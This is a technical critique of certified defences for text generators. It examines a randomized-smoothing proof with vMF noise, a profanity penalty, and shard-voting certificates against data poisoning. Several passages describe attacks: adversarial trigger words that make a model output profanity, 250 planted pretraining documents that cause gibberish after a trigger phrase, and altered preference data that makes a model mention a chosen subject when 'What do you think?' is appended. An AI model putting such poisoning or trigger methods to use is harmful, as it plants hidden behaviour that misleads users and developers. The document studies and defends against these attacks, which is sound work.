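Write g_t(h) for the decoder's probabilities at step t, one for each token in the vocabulary. The smoothed decoder g*_t averages them over the noise:

g*_t(h) = the average of g_t(h + ε) when ε follows vMF(μ, κ).

Let k* be the most probable token under g*_t(h) and k′ the runner-up, with averaged probabilities g*_t,k*(h) and g*_t,k′(h). Theorem 3.1 states that the output at step t does not change when h shifts by any vector within the radius

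R = ½ (Φ⁻¹(g*_t,k*(h)) − Φ⁻¹(g*_t,k′(h))).

This looks like the Gaussian formula with σ = 1, but Φ now stands for the cumulative distribution function of the vMF distribution, which the appendix defines as

Φ(a) = C_p(κ) ∫₀ᵃ exp(κ μᵀv) dv.

The concentration κ therefore affects the radius both through the averaged probabilities and through Φ. The proof measures the shift by its Euclidean length.

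Each new noise distribution needs its own derivation because the form of the radius depends on the noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) derives radii for many distributions. In one example, the density is proportional to exp(−‖x‖∞/λ), where ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of x and λ sets the spread. The radius is at least 2dλ(ρ − ½), where d is the number of dimensions and ρ is the probability of the top class. This formula has no Φ⁻¹, and it measures a shift by summing the absolute changes in all the entries. Zhang and colleagues derive their vMF formula by following Salman and colleagues' Gaussian proof, but their derivation has gaps that put the radius in doubt.

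The theorem's wording is also stronger than its proof. As worded, g*_t(h) equals g*_t(h + ε) for every shift ε within R, which would mean that none of the averaged probabilities change. The proof is only meant to show that k* stays more probable than k′, which is enough for greedy decoding.

Zhang and colleagues also state the guarantee more broadly, saying that the smoothed model produces exactly the same sequence as the original decoder g as long as the edits keep h within R. For a whole sequence, R has to be the smallest of the radii at its steps. The comparison with g is harder to justify, because averaging can itself change the top token. Suppose g gives "a" a probability of 0.5 and "terrible" 0.3 at the exact h, but these probabilities average 0.40 and 0.45 over the noise. The smoothed decoder chooses "terrible", and the theorem guarantees that choice even though g would have chosen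 "a".

Averaging probabilities also tends to give a smaller certified radius for text than counting votes. Suppose the decoder gives "a" a probability of 0.5 and "terrible" 0.3 on every noisy run. The word "a" wins every vote, so under Gaussian noise 1,000 votes would certify a radius of 2.46σ. The averaged probabilities stay at 0.5 and 0.3 however many runs we average, and the Gaussian formula gives a radius of only 0.26σ for them. Several continuations of a sentence are often reasonable, so a decoder can consistently rank the same word first without giving it a high probability.

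### Algorithm 1, step by step

A decoder that has never been trained on noisy representations will probably perform badly on them, and its radii will be small. To prevent this, Algorithm 1 trains the model first with pattern-eliminating training (PET), which penalises outputs close to listed profanities, and then with TRT.

1. For each batch of sentence pairs, perturb h with vMF noise and generate several variants of each output. Update the whole model on the ordinary training loss plus the PET penalty.
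2. When PET is finished, freeze the encoder, so that each training sentence keeps the same h from then on.
3. For each sentence in a new batch, draw m noise vectors from the vMF distribution.
4. Search the neighbourhood of h for the representation h* that most increases the loss on the correct output. This stands in for an attacker's edit.
5. Collect these perturbed representations, pair them with the target outputs, and update only the decoder on them.

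For the token Y_t at step t, the search in step 4 looks for

h* = the h′ that maximises L(h′; Y_t) subject to d(h, h′) ≤ R,

where L is the same combined loss as in PET, computed from h′ instead of from the words. If the correct next token is "a", the search looks for a nearby h′ at which the decoder gives "a" a low probability, and training then raises that probability.

The TRT phase closely follows a procedure that Salman and colleagues had designed for images. In their version, each step of the search moves the input in the direction that most increases

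−log of the average of F(x′ + δᵢ)_y over the m noise samples δᵢ,

where F(·)_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. Taking the average before the logarithm matters, because the search then attacks the smoothed classifier itself. Averaging the separate losses instead would look for an input that fools the unsmoothed network despite the noise, and Cohen and colleagues had found such attacks ineffective. Salman and colleagues reuse the same noise samples at every step of the search and then train on the attacked image with each sample added to it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this raised the share of images correctly classified with a certified radius of 0.5 from 43% to 58%.

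Zhang and colleagues say that step 4 uses the noise samples, but they don't give a formula. They also don't say whether the decoder trains on h* itself or on h* plus noise, or how to combine the searches for different output tokens. Several numerical settings are missing too, and the table compares them with Salman and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10.

| Setting | Salman and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
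|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, σ from 0.12 to 1 | vMF, κ = 10 |
| Noise samples per example in training | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | m, no value given |
| Steps in the search | 2 to 10 | Not given |
| Radius of the search | 0.25 to 2 | R, no value given |
| Noise samples per certificate | 100,000 | Not given |
| Chance that a certificate is wrong | 0.1% | Not given |

The search radius and the certified radius are both written R, but they can't simply be the same number. The certified radius depends on the trained decoder and varies by sentence and token, while the search needs a limit before training is complete. The two radii may also measure different distances. The search uses a distance d, which Zhang and colleagues elsewhere define as cosine distance, while the proof uses Euclidean distance. For vectors of length one, a Euclidean distance of 0.25 is a cosine distance of about 0.03.

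### Training on noise and averaging over noise

Training on perturbed representations doesn't produce a certificate. Salman and colleagues call their adversarial training a heuristic that offers no provable robustness by itself. They get their guarantees after training, by running the network on many noisy copies of each input and applying Cohen and colleagues' formula. Training affects only the size of the certified radii.

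The same applies to a generator. Theorem 3.1 concerns g*, the average over the noise, so for every output token the system has to draw noise vectors, run the decoder on each noisy h, average the probabilities and choose the top token. A decoder trained with Algorithm 1 and then run once per token without noise may resist triggers better than before, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

Zhang and colleagues define g* as an average, but they also describe it as a model with the same architecture as g, whose decoder Algorithm 1 updates. They don't say whether the outputs in their experiments came from averaging or from a single run. They must have estimated the averaged probabilities, because they compare the shifts caused by successful attacks with certified radii, but they don't report how many noise vectors they used or what confidence level they required.

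A certificate can be useless if it is based on too few noise vectors. If ten runs all agree, the Gaussian calculation gives a 99.9% confidence lower bound on p_A of only 0.501, and a radius of 0.003σ.

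## Whether the certified radius holds

The published radius does not follow from the published proof. Zhang and colleagues' Appendix A, which they call a proof sketch, follows the Gaussian argument of Salman and colleagues almost line by line but omits the inequality that argument depends on. Centring the noise on h does give a sound radius, but it is far smaller than the published one when the noise is weak enough for the decoder to read h clearly.

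### The missing inequality

The last step of the proof is sound. If Φ⁻¹(g*) never changes by more than the distance h moves, then the top token's value can fall, and the runner-up's can rise, by at most that distance, so the two can't meet until h has moved by half the gap between them. The proof depends on that assumption, which is Lemma A.2 in the appendix.

As h moves, Φ⁻¹(g*) changes at the rate

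(slope of g*) / Φ′(Φ⁻¹(g*)),

where the slope of g* is the change in a token's averaged probability per unit of movement in h, and Φ′ is the slope of Φ. The lemma needs this ratio to be at most 1, so the slope of g* must be at most Φ′(Φ⁻¹(g*)). The appendix drops the denominator and argues only that the slope of g* is at most 1.

If Φ is the normal distribution, Φ′ is the height of the bell curve. The lemma then allows a slope of at most 0.40 when the averaged probability is 0.5, 0.18 when it is 0.9, and 0.03 when it is 0.99. A slope of 1 at a probability of 0.9 would pass the appendix's test, but Φ⁻¹(g*) would change 5.7 times as fast as the lemma allows.

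If the top token has an averaged probability of 0.9 and the runner-up has 0.05, the published formula with the normal Φ gives a radius of ½(1.28 + 1.64) = 1.46. If we know only that slopes are at most 1, moving h by 0.425 could bring the two probabilities to 0.475 each, so no larger radius would be safe.

Salman and colleagues prove the full inequality for Gaussian noise. With σ = 1, the slope in a direction u is

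the average of f(x + ε)(ε·u) over the noise ε,

where f is the unsmoothed probability of the token. Its values lie between 0 and 1, and their average is p. To make the slope as large as possible, f should be 1 on the noise vectors that point furthest along u and 0 on the rest. For p = 0.9, that leaves out only the tenth of the noise that points furthest backwards. Over all the noise, ε·u averages zero. The excluded tenth averages −1.75 and would have contributed −0.18, so the other nine tenths contribute +0.18, exactly the height of the bell curve at that point. As p approaches 1, there is less and less to leave out and the largest possible slope shrinks towards zero. The appendix never uses the value of p, only that the noise has length one and that probabilities don't exceed one.

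### A gradient and a Φ that don't fit the noise

Even the bound of 1 depends on a formula for a different distribution. Lemma A.2 in the appendix uses Stein's lemma, which gives the gradient as the average of f(x + ε)(ε·u), but draws ε from the vMF distribution. Stein's lemma comes from differentiating the Gaussian density, which produces a factor of ε, whereas differentiating the vMF term exp(κμᵀε) produces a factor of κμ. Lemma A.1 does use κμ, and concludes that the slope is at most κ. The two lemmas therefore give different gradients for the same function. At the reported κ = 10, the limit on the slope is 10 in Lemma A.1 and 1 in Lemma A.2, and the final step uses only Lemma A.2.

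*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar gradient formula for any noise density whose derivatives have finite integrals over the whole space. The result doesn't apply to the vMF distribution, because its samples all lie on the surface of a sphere. That surface has no volume, so the distribution has no density over the surrounding space.

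The appendix defines Φ as the integral of the vMF density from 0 to a number a, but that density covers directions in many dimensions, so "from 0 to a" doesn't specify a region of the sphere. One could read Φ as the distribution of the cosine between a noise vector and μ. In 256 dimensions with κ = 10, that reading gives a radius of about 0.09 for the example, while the normal distribution gives 1.46. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they computed Φ⁻¹, so we can't tell which of these results their reported radii resemble.

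As of February 2026, the ACL Anthology, the online archive that hosts Zhang and colleagues' paper, listed no correction or revised version.

### Noise added to h

The formula is false with the normal Φ when noise with a fixed mean direction is added to h, which is the case the equations describe. This makes the gaps in the proof more serious.

Every h has length one, so for any two of them there is a third point on the unit sphere within 1.414 of both, even if the two are exactly opposite. Suppose the smoothed decoder begins its output with "food" for one review and with "the" for another, each time with probability 0.9 against 0.05 for the runner-up. The radius of 1.46 then guarantees both "food" and "the" as the first word at the third point, which is impossible because greedy decoding can choose only one.

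Such a decoder is easy to build, because adding the noise leaves h readable. The noise is nearly perpendicular to h, so the dot product of h + ε with h stays close to 1, almost always within 0.25. For the opposite representation, −h, it stays close to −1. A decoder that checks the sign of this dot product can tell the two apart on practically every run and assign arbitrarily high probability to a different token for each.

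No other formula based on the averaged probabilities would work here either. Because ε has length one, the noisy copies of h all lie on a sphere of radius one around h, and those of another representation h′ lie on a sphere of the same radius around h′. In three dimensions, two such spheres meet in a circle at most, which has no area, so a random point on either sphere has zero probability of landing on it. The same is true in 256 dimensions. The decoder's output on noisy copies of h therefore does not constrain its output on noisy copies of h′, however close h′ is. It could output "a" every time for h and an expletive every time for h′. Gaussian noise avoids this because the distributions around any two points overlap everywhere.

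A trained network wouldn't usually jump so abruptly, but the theorem assumes nothing about how steep the decoder is. Dividing h + ε by its length would put all the noisy copies on one sphere, where the distributions for neighbouring representations do overlap. That might allow a guarantee, but its formula would have to be derived separately.

Using the Gaussian formula outside its assumptions has produced false certificates elsewhere. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) study classifiers that discard some noisy inputs and count votes only among the rest. In one example, an input at −0.1 gets 57.6% of the counted votes for its label, and the usual formula certifies a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The researchers also found verified label changes inside such radii for a released confidence filter. In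 the 2021 experiment, some successful attacks likewise fell inside the computed radius.

### Noise centred on h

The simplest repair is to draw a random direction z from a vMF distribution with mean h and give z to the decoder, instead of adding a random direction to h. Zhang and colleagues come close to this when they describe the noise in pattern-eliminating training as lying "around" the encoded representation, but their equations and reported μ use a fixed mean.

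The density of z is now proportional to exp(κhᵀz). If h turns towards a perpendicular direction u, the density at z changes at the relative rate κuᵀz, which is never more than κ. *Locally Private Inference for Riemannian Stochastic Optimization* (2026) gives the same limit for the gradient of the vMF log-density along the sphere. Each token's averaged probability therefore changes by at most κ per radian, which is what Lemma A.1 was meant to establish. If h turns by an angle θ, the top token loses at most κθ and the runner-up gains at most κθ, so the top token is safe while

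θ < (p_A − p_B) / (2κ).

For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 and κ = 10, the limit is 0.85/20 = 0.0425 radians, or 2.4 degrees. The published 1.46 is a straight-line distance, equivalent to an angle of 94 degrees. This repair can never certify more than 1/(2κ), however confident the decoder is. Salman and colleagues also prove a plain slope bound for Gaussian noise. Its radius is likewise capped, at 0.63, while the radius from their full inequality grows without limit as the top probability approaches 1.

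Work on privacy leads to a better repair. Weggenmann (2023), in *Differential Privacy for Sequential and Directional Data*, protects sensitive directions, such as positions on the globe, by releasing a vMF sample centred on the true direction. If two true directions are θ apart, the probability of any set of released results differs between them by a factor of at most exp(κθ). Applied to the decoder, this means that the top token keeps at least p_A exp(−κθ) and the runner-up reaches at most p_B exp(κθ). The top token is therefore safe while

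θ < ln(p_A / p_B) / (2κ).

In the example, this radius is 0.14 radians, or 8.3 degrees. It is never smaller than the radius from the slope bound, and it grows without limit as the runner-up's probability approaches zero.

Yang and colleagues offer a more general way to avoid borrowing someone else's Φ. For a given kind of noise, they find s(p), the largest slope that any classifier can have at probability p. For a top probability ρ above one half, the radius is then at least

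R = ∫ dp / s(p), taken from 1 − ρ to ½.

For Gaussian noise with σ = 1, s(p) is the height of the bell curve and the integral is Φ⁻¹(ρ), the familiar result. Their method is for noise that shifts with the input, so using it here would require replacing shifts with rotations.

For centred vMF noise, we can also compute the best possible radius directly. The ratio between the densities around h and h′ depends only on z's position along the line from h to h′. The easiest decoder to fool therefore has flat boundaries perpendicular to that line, as in the Gaussian case. In 256 dimensions, z's position along the line is approximately normal. If A is the average cosine between z and its mean direction, moving h by a distance c shifts this position by c√(Aκ) standard deviations. In the worst case, the runner-up becomes as likely as the top candidate when the shift reaches 1.46 standard deviations.

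So 1.46 is a number of standard deviations of the noise, not a distance in h. The Gaussian formula multiplies it by σ to get a distance, but the published vMF formula, read with the normal Φ, has no corresponding factor. The table gives the calculated radii in degrees for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 and an h with 256 entries.

| Basis for the radius | κ = 10 | κ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula with the normal Φ | 94° | 94° |
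| Slope bound | 2.4° | 0.02° |
| Privacy bound | 8.3° | 0.08° |
| Best possible for centred noise | Whole sphere | 2.8° |

At κ = 1,000, some decoders change their output after h moves by only 0.05, so the published radius is about 30 times too large. The radius starts to be too large at a κ of about 16. Below that, it would hold for centred noise. This seems to support the reported κ = 10, where the best possible certificate covers every possible h.

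### A decoder that ignores its input

That certificate covers everything because the noise hides h. At κ = 10 in 256 dimensions, the directions sampled around any h are spread almost evenly over the sphere. If the encoder produces one of two opposite representations, the best possible guess of which one, given a single noisy sample, is right 73% of the time. If every entry of μ is 1/256, as printed, the effective concentration is only 0.625, and the best guess from a sample centred on h with that concentration is right 52% of the time.

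A decoder that receives h only through such samples can't respond to it much. If it gives a token probability 0.9 and the runner-up 0.05 for one review, it must rank that token first for every other review too. Neither a trigger nor a genuine change of subject can then change the choice. In the extreme case, a decoder that writes "food is always a complete waste of money ." for every input has an unlimited certified radius but is useless for rewriting a review of a hairdresser.

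Weggenmann notes that privacy applications typically prefer small values of κ because their purpose is to conceal the input. A text generator needs noise that conceals a trigger's effect on h but preserves the sentence's meaning. Work on images counts a certificate only when the certified label is also correct, which excludes predictions that are stable but wrong. A comparable test for text would measure the quality of the averaged decoder's sentences along with their radii.

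The defended model in the 2021 experiment kept the subject of the restaurant line, so its output still depended on h. The reported settings must therefore have affected the decoder in some other way. The noise may have been added to h, which leaves h readable but gives no general guarantee, or the outputs may have come from a decoder running without noise.

The appendix's averaging formula also describes a decoder that ignores its input, probably because of a slip in the notation. It weights the decoder's probabilities at each point t of the sphere by exp(κμᵀ(h − t)), which equals exp(κμᵀh) × exp(−κμᵀt). The first factor is the same for every token and the second doesn't involve h, so changing h scales every token's score equally and never changes their order. A correct formula would give t zero weight unless h − t has length one.

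### From the encoded representation to the words

Zhang and colleagues had good reason to certify h, since one radius there can cover many kinds of edit. The 2021 framework does not bound how far an edit can move h, but a sound proof about the decoder would still be useful, because it could be combined with such a bound if somebody later proved one.

Khilji and colleagues require such a bound whenever a learned network produces the vector on which the noise is centred. For the encoder in the 2021 framework, the only bound we have is the sphere's diameter of 2, which would allow a single trigger word to move h anywhere on the sphere.

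No small bound on how far a one-word substitution moves h could hold for every word. Replacing "food" with "staff" in the review line ought to change the output. If the decoder picks different first tokens for the two inputs and both choices have certified radii, the certified regions can't overlap, so the substitution must move h by at least the sum of the two radii. A useful bound would have to depend on the sentence and on which words an attacker may use.

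Newer work supplies the missing half for inputs that can change continuously. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the input of an encoder and guarantees that the cosine between the clean and the attacked representation is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the normal distribution, ε is the length of the change to the input, and S is a score between 0 and 1 for how similar the representation stays under noise. One of its results gives the radius within which the cosine stays at or above 0.5, meaning that the representation turns by at most 60 degrees. To stay within the 2.8 degrees that a decoder might tolerate at κ = 1,000, the cosine would have to be at least 0.9988. That requires S to be above 0.9994 even for a vanishingly small change. Replacing a word is never that small a change.

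In models with attention, the radius also fails to cover inserted words, whether or not it is sound. The theorem compares h with h + ε, where ε must have as many entries as h. A trigger inserted into the review line adds a vector, which increases h from 2,560 entries to 2,816, so no ε can describe the change.

One could pad the shorter representation with zeros. Suppose an attacker appends a one-word trigger to the review line, and assume that the ten original vectors don't change and that all eleven vectors have equal length. After the framework scales h to length one, the cosine between the padded original and the new representation is √(10/11), which puts them 0.31 apart, at an angle of about 18 degrees. The best possible radius in the running example, with 2,816 entries and κ = 1,000, is only about 0.08. If the trigger goes at the front instead, every original vector shifts by one place.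 If neighbouring vectors are unrelated, the old and new representations are then about 1.41 apart, at roughly a right angle.

Averaging the vectors would give h a fixed size, but an attention decoder doesn't use a fixed average and can put most of the weight on the trigger. If the trigger's vector gets a weight of 0.9, the other ten together contribute only a tenth of what the decoder receives, even if none of them has changed. A certificate for the average would therefore not cover the trigger's effect through attention, unless the decoder received only that average. Methods that count changed words directly, using interval bounds or random deletions, don't need a distance between encoded representations.

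## Removing the learned pattern during training

A stability certificate is useful only if the clean output is acceptable. The 2021 framework relies on *pattern-eliminating training* (PET) for this, but PET carries no guarantee. Existing certificates against bad training data use a different method, voting among many separately trained models.

### The penalty, step by step

No list of profanities is complete, so Zhang and colleagues use 50 frequent entries from a public list as seeds, hoping that unlisted expletives will have vectors similar to those of listed ones. For each training pair, PET works as follows.

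1. Encode the input as h, add m random noise vectors to it, and let the decoder write one sentence from each noisy copy.
2. Run the m sentences and the 50 seeds through the encoder to get a vector for each.
3. Compute the cosine distance d between every sentence and every seed.
4. Turn each distance into a penalty, max(ζ, exp(−d)), where ζ is a fixed floor.
5. Keep only the largest penalty among all the sentences and seeds.

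L_PET is the average of this largest penalty over the training pairs. The total loss is

L = L_S2S + λ L_PET,

where L_S2S is the ordinary training loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

With ζ = 0.7, the penalty stays at 0.7 once d exceeds −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. Suppose the noisy copies of the review line produce three sentences, whose nearest seeds are at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their penalties are 0.82, 0.7 and 0.7, so training acts only on the first sentence. Once that sentence is also more than 0.36 from every seed, L_PET has no further effect on this pair.

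Zhang and colleagues write that the penalty acts on outputs within a distance ζ of a seed, but their formula sets the limit at −ln ζ. The two limits are equal only when ζ is about 0.57. Under the formula, raising ζ shrinks the penalised zone, which disappears at ζ = 1. They don't report the values of ζ, λ or m.

The seeds are words or short phrases, while the outputs are whole sentences. In "food is [expletive], not worth at all", six of the seven words are harmless, so the sentence's vector may point well away from the expletive's vector. The loss does not directly measure whether the expletive appears.

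### Gradients and generated words

Training adjusts each parameter according to how a small change in it would change the loss, but a small change rarely alters which word the decoder chooses. If the decoder gives "complete" a probability of 0.5 and "total" 0.3, a tiny change in a parameter shifts the probabilities but leaves "complete" in the sentence, so the penalty stays the same. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the decoder's parameters is therefore zero almost everywhere.

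Two known workarounds let gradients pass through the discrete choice of words. *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards* (2020) replaces each generated word with an average of all the word embeddings, weighted by the decoder's probabilities. An expletive with a probability of 0.1 then contributes a tenth of its embedding, and training can reduce that share gradually. However, the average is not the embedding of any real word. The straight-through Gumbel-softmax computes the loss from a real sampled word but the gradient as if the output were a smooth mixture of words. According to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a lower temperature in that mixture makes the gradient less biased but noisier.

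Zhang and colleagues don't say how they handled the problem. If they did nothing, the penalty could still have changed the encoder, because the encoder computes the vectors that PET compares and is still being trained at this stage. Training could then have reduced the penalty by moving the seeds' vectors away from the sentences' vectors, without directly teaching the decoder to stop writing expletives. The same could happen with either workaround, although a separate sentence encoder with fixed parameters would prevent it.

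### The gradient-norm argument

Zhang and colleagues argue that keeping the largest penalty instead of the average also makes the penalty smoother. They interpret PET as adding a term proportional to the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the penalty changes around the target output.

Suppose a loss rises by 2 for each unit of movement in some direction, and the noise is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The noise doesn't change the average loss. But if we draw two noisy copies and keep the worse one, the loss rises by 0.2 three times out of four and falls by 0.2 otherwise, an average increase of 0.1. Doubling the slope would double this increase, so training on the worse copy favours gentler slopes.

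Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, prove a general version. They assume Gaussian noise that is centred on the example x and spreads equally in all directions, with standard deviation σ, and a loss that is twice differentiable. The expected largest loss among m noisy copies is then

L(x) + c‖∇L(x)‖ + terms of order σ²,

where c lies between 0.23σ√(log m) and 1.41σ√(log m). The noise has to be small, or the remaining terms may outweigh the gradient term.

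PET doesn't meet these conditions. Its noise has the same length as h, and it affects a sentence's vector only by changing whole words. Zhang and colleagues expand the penalty around the target sentence, which works only if the generated sentences stay close to it. They also state that the gradient-norm formula always holds "given an appropriate constant". For a single training pair, this is trivially true whenever the gradient isn't zero, because dividing one side by the other gives such a constant. In *MaxUp*, however, the constant c is the same for every example.

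The derivation also starts from the average penalty over the seeds, while PET uses the worst seed. Suppose there is no noise, and the target sentence is at a distance of 0.1 from one seed and 0.9 from another. With ζ = 0.7, the penalties are 0.90 and 0.70, which average 0.80. Using the maximum instead raises the penalty by 0.10, and this increase does not come from a gradient.

Even where the argument holds, the worst of a few random draws is much weaker than a deliberate attack of the same size. A typical Gaussian noise vector in 256 dimensions is about 16σ long, but the best of four such vectors moves only about 1.03σ on average in the direction that raises the loss fastest. An attacker who moved the full 16σ in that direction would raise a linear loss about 16 times as much.

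### Why a low penalty proves little

If PET reduced the penalty to its lowest possible value for every training pair, the sampled outputs for those pairs would be far from the 50 seeds, as measured by the encoder. This wouldn't limit what the generator writes for a new input, let alone one designed by an attacker. In the 2021 experiment, PET reduced the number of successful attacks but did not stop them all.

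The two parts of the loss can also conflict. If the target sentence in a training pair contains an expletive, L_S2S rewards the model for reproducing it, while L_PET penalises the model if the sentence comes too close to a seed. *DETER* (2026) describes a similar conflict in language models trained to suppress medical knowledge. In a model with 113 million parameters, suppression made the knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning even when the medical documents stayed in the training data. Removing those documents as well gave a much better trade-off with general performance.

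It is less clear that removing documents would help with profanity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering the training data durably limited a model's knowledge relevant to biological threats, but apparently did not give the same protection against toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), adding text from the forum 4chan made the base model more toxic, yet the model became less toxic once the researchers steered it away from such language. One suggested explanation is that developers can steer a model away from toxicity only if the model represents toxicity well.

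Other methods that penalise outputs have proved fragile. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, report that earlier methods made toxic text less likely but left toxic "directions" in the model's internal vectors. Adversarial prompts or a little fine-tuning, in some cases on only ten examples, could bring the toxic text back. Their method trains the model until a small classifier can't distinguish its internal vectors for toxic text from those for harmless text. On the smallest model they tested, this gave an average toxicity score of 0.096, compared with 0.139 for the best method that worked on output probabilities. It also resisted attacks better, though again only in tests and without a proof.

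### Voting across shards

We can certify robustness against bad training data by limiting how much each training example can influence the final system. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split a training set into separate shards, train one classifier on each, and take the majority vote. A hash function assigns each example to a shard based on its content, so adding or removing one example affects only one shard. The proof assumes the worst case, in which an attacker who changes a single example in a shard completely controls the vote of the classifier trained on it.

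Each corrupted shard can move one vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. A lead of at least 2k + 1 votes therefore guarantees the result against k changed examples. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted training images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10.

This certificate proves stability, and Ghitu and Wicker extend it to validity with *Targeted Partition Aggregation* (TPA), which computes how many shards an attacker would have to corrupt to make a specific unwanted token win. The attack that needs the fewest shards takes votes from the leading token until it ties with the second, then from both until they tie with the third, and so on, giving each vote it takes to the target.

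Suppose ten models vote on the word after "food is always", and "a" gets six votes, "terrible" gets four and an expletive gets none. An attacker who corrupts four shards can move three votes from "a" and one from "terrible" to the expletive, which then wins with four votes against three for each of the others. Corrupting three shards isn't enough, because the other two words still share seven votes and one of them must have at least four. Stability is much weaker here, since a single corrupted shard can tie "a" and "terrible" at five votes each.

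Ghitu and Wicker's printed formula for this count needs a correction. It gives the target's final number of votes, so we have to subtract the votes the target had before the attack. If the target is the runner-up in a 260 to 240 vote, the printed formula gives 250, but corrupting 11 shards is enough to make the target win. The two counts agree only when the target starts with no votes, as in the example above. Ghitu and Wicker don't say whether the code used in their experiments subtracts the initial votes.

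### What the voting models achieved

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker certified an assistant that chooses software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter language model on each. They counted every valid tool call except the one the models chose as an unwanted output. The median radius was 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data. The largest possible radius is about 250, half the number of shards, so if the code subtracts the target's existing votes, nearly all the models must have agreed in the typical case.

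The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare the ensemble with a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so we don't know how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds. Running the models in parallel could reduce this to 0.3 seconds, but would require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each model made the ensemble about six times faster, but reduced the median radius to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

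Ghitu and Wicker also tried having each model write a phrase of several tokens by itself before the ensemble votes on the whole phrase. With five-token phrases, checking for a harmful response takes a fifth as many rounds, and the guarantees were similar to those from voting on single tokens. Longer phrases tend to split the vote, because models may word the same content differently.

A second experiment used 20 shards of human preference data, which developers use to make a model more helpful and less harmful. The table gives the share of test prompts for which Ghitu and Wicker could certify the first token of the response. For validity, the target was the first token of a helpful but potentially unsafe response.

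| Model | Stability, 5 changed examples | Validity, 5 changed examples | Stability, 9 changed examples | Validity, 9 changed examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 70.2% | 99.1% | 45.5% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45.2% | 98.5% | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 67.4% | 95.6% | 22.5% | 38.6% |

The stability and validity tests used slightly different sampling temperatures, but the differences at five changed examples are large. At nine changed examples, an attacker controls almost half of the 20 votes, and both guarantees become much weaker. A certificate for a whole batch of prompts does better, because the attacker has to use the same corrupted shards against all of them. It raised the figure for Gemma2-2B at nine changed examples from 26.2% to 95.5%. This certificate applies to the batch as a whole, so it doesn't identify which prompts are safe.

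Ghitu and Wicker then ran an actual attack on the 20-shard ensembles. They altered about 10% of the preference data so that adding "What do you think?" to a prompt would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. They measured success as how much more often the subject appeared than it did with a model trained on clean data. Voting reduced the attack's success in every test across three models, four subjects and two temperatures. The highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, while the rate for every ensemble was below 6%.

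The certificate can't explain this result, since altering 10% of the data would normally affect every shard. Each model in the ensemble also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so the ensemble may have resisted the attack partly because its models learned less from the altered examples.

### How much bad data, and of what kind

A radius of 249 examples is close to the size of a realistic attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 made every model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each model in these experiments saw all the planted documents.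 If 250 documents were spread over 500 shards, there would be an average of one for every two models, so TPA's assumption that one bad example controls a model's vote is very cautious.

However, the tool-choosing certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so a document planted in the pretraining data could influence every vote.

Ordinary profanity poses a different problem because there is so much of it. Zhang and colleagues trained on 240,000 sentence pairs, and even in their cleanest setting about 1,200 of them (0.5%) contained profanity. Spread at random over 500 shards, these pairs would reach about 455 shards, far more than any vote could tolerate. A guarantee against 1,200 arbitrary examples would need more than 2,400 shards, with fewer than 100 pairs in each. That might be enough to fine-tune a pretrained model, but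 hardly enough to train an encoder-decoder from scratch, as Zhang and colleagues did. This limit may be hard to avoid. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if shard voting uses the method that learns from the fewest examples, no defence can tolerate more bad examples by more than a constant factor.

Ghitu and Wicker leave triggered backdoors as an open problem, along with attacks through the input. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted through the training data, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) is more optimistic about backdoors in classifiers, noting that shard voting also protects inputs that contain a trigger, as long as the trigger wouldn't work on models trained on clean data. Seq2Sick doesn't meet that condition, because it finds its trigger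 words after training and needs no planted examples.

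## The style-transfer experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested both parts of their framework on one task, turning favourable Yelp reviews into unfavourable ones. The Seq2Sick attack made the undefended model produce profanity in at least 94 of 100 test sentences, compared with 15 to 22 for the fully defended model. Most of the improvement came from PET, the profanity penalty, which carries no guarantee. Some attacks also succeeded inside the radius where the output was certified not to change. Zhang and colleagues mention dialogue generation as a second task in their abstract, but they report no results for it.

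### Data, model and attacks

Zhang and colleagues counted Yelp reviews rated below three on the one-to-five scale as negative and all others as positive. They had no negative rewrites of the positive sentences to train on, so they built artificial pairs with a method from Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*. For Yelp, the method treats a phrase as a marker of sentiment if it occurs over 15 times as often in one class as in the other, after adding one to both counts. It deletes the markers from a sentence and fills in new ones, usually with help from a similar sentence of the opposite sentiment. For example, it would delete "delicious" from "The chicken was delicious" and might insert "bland".

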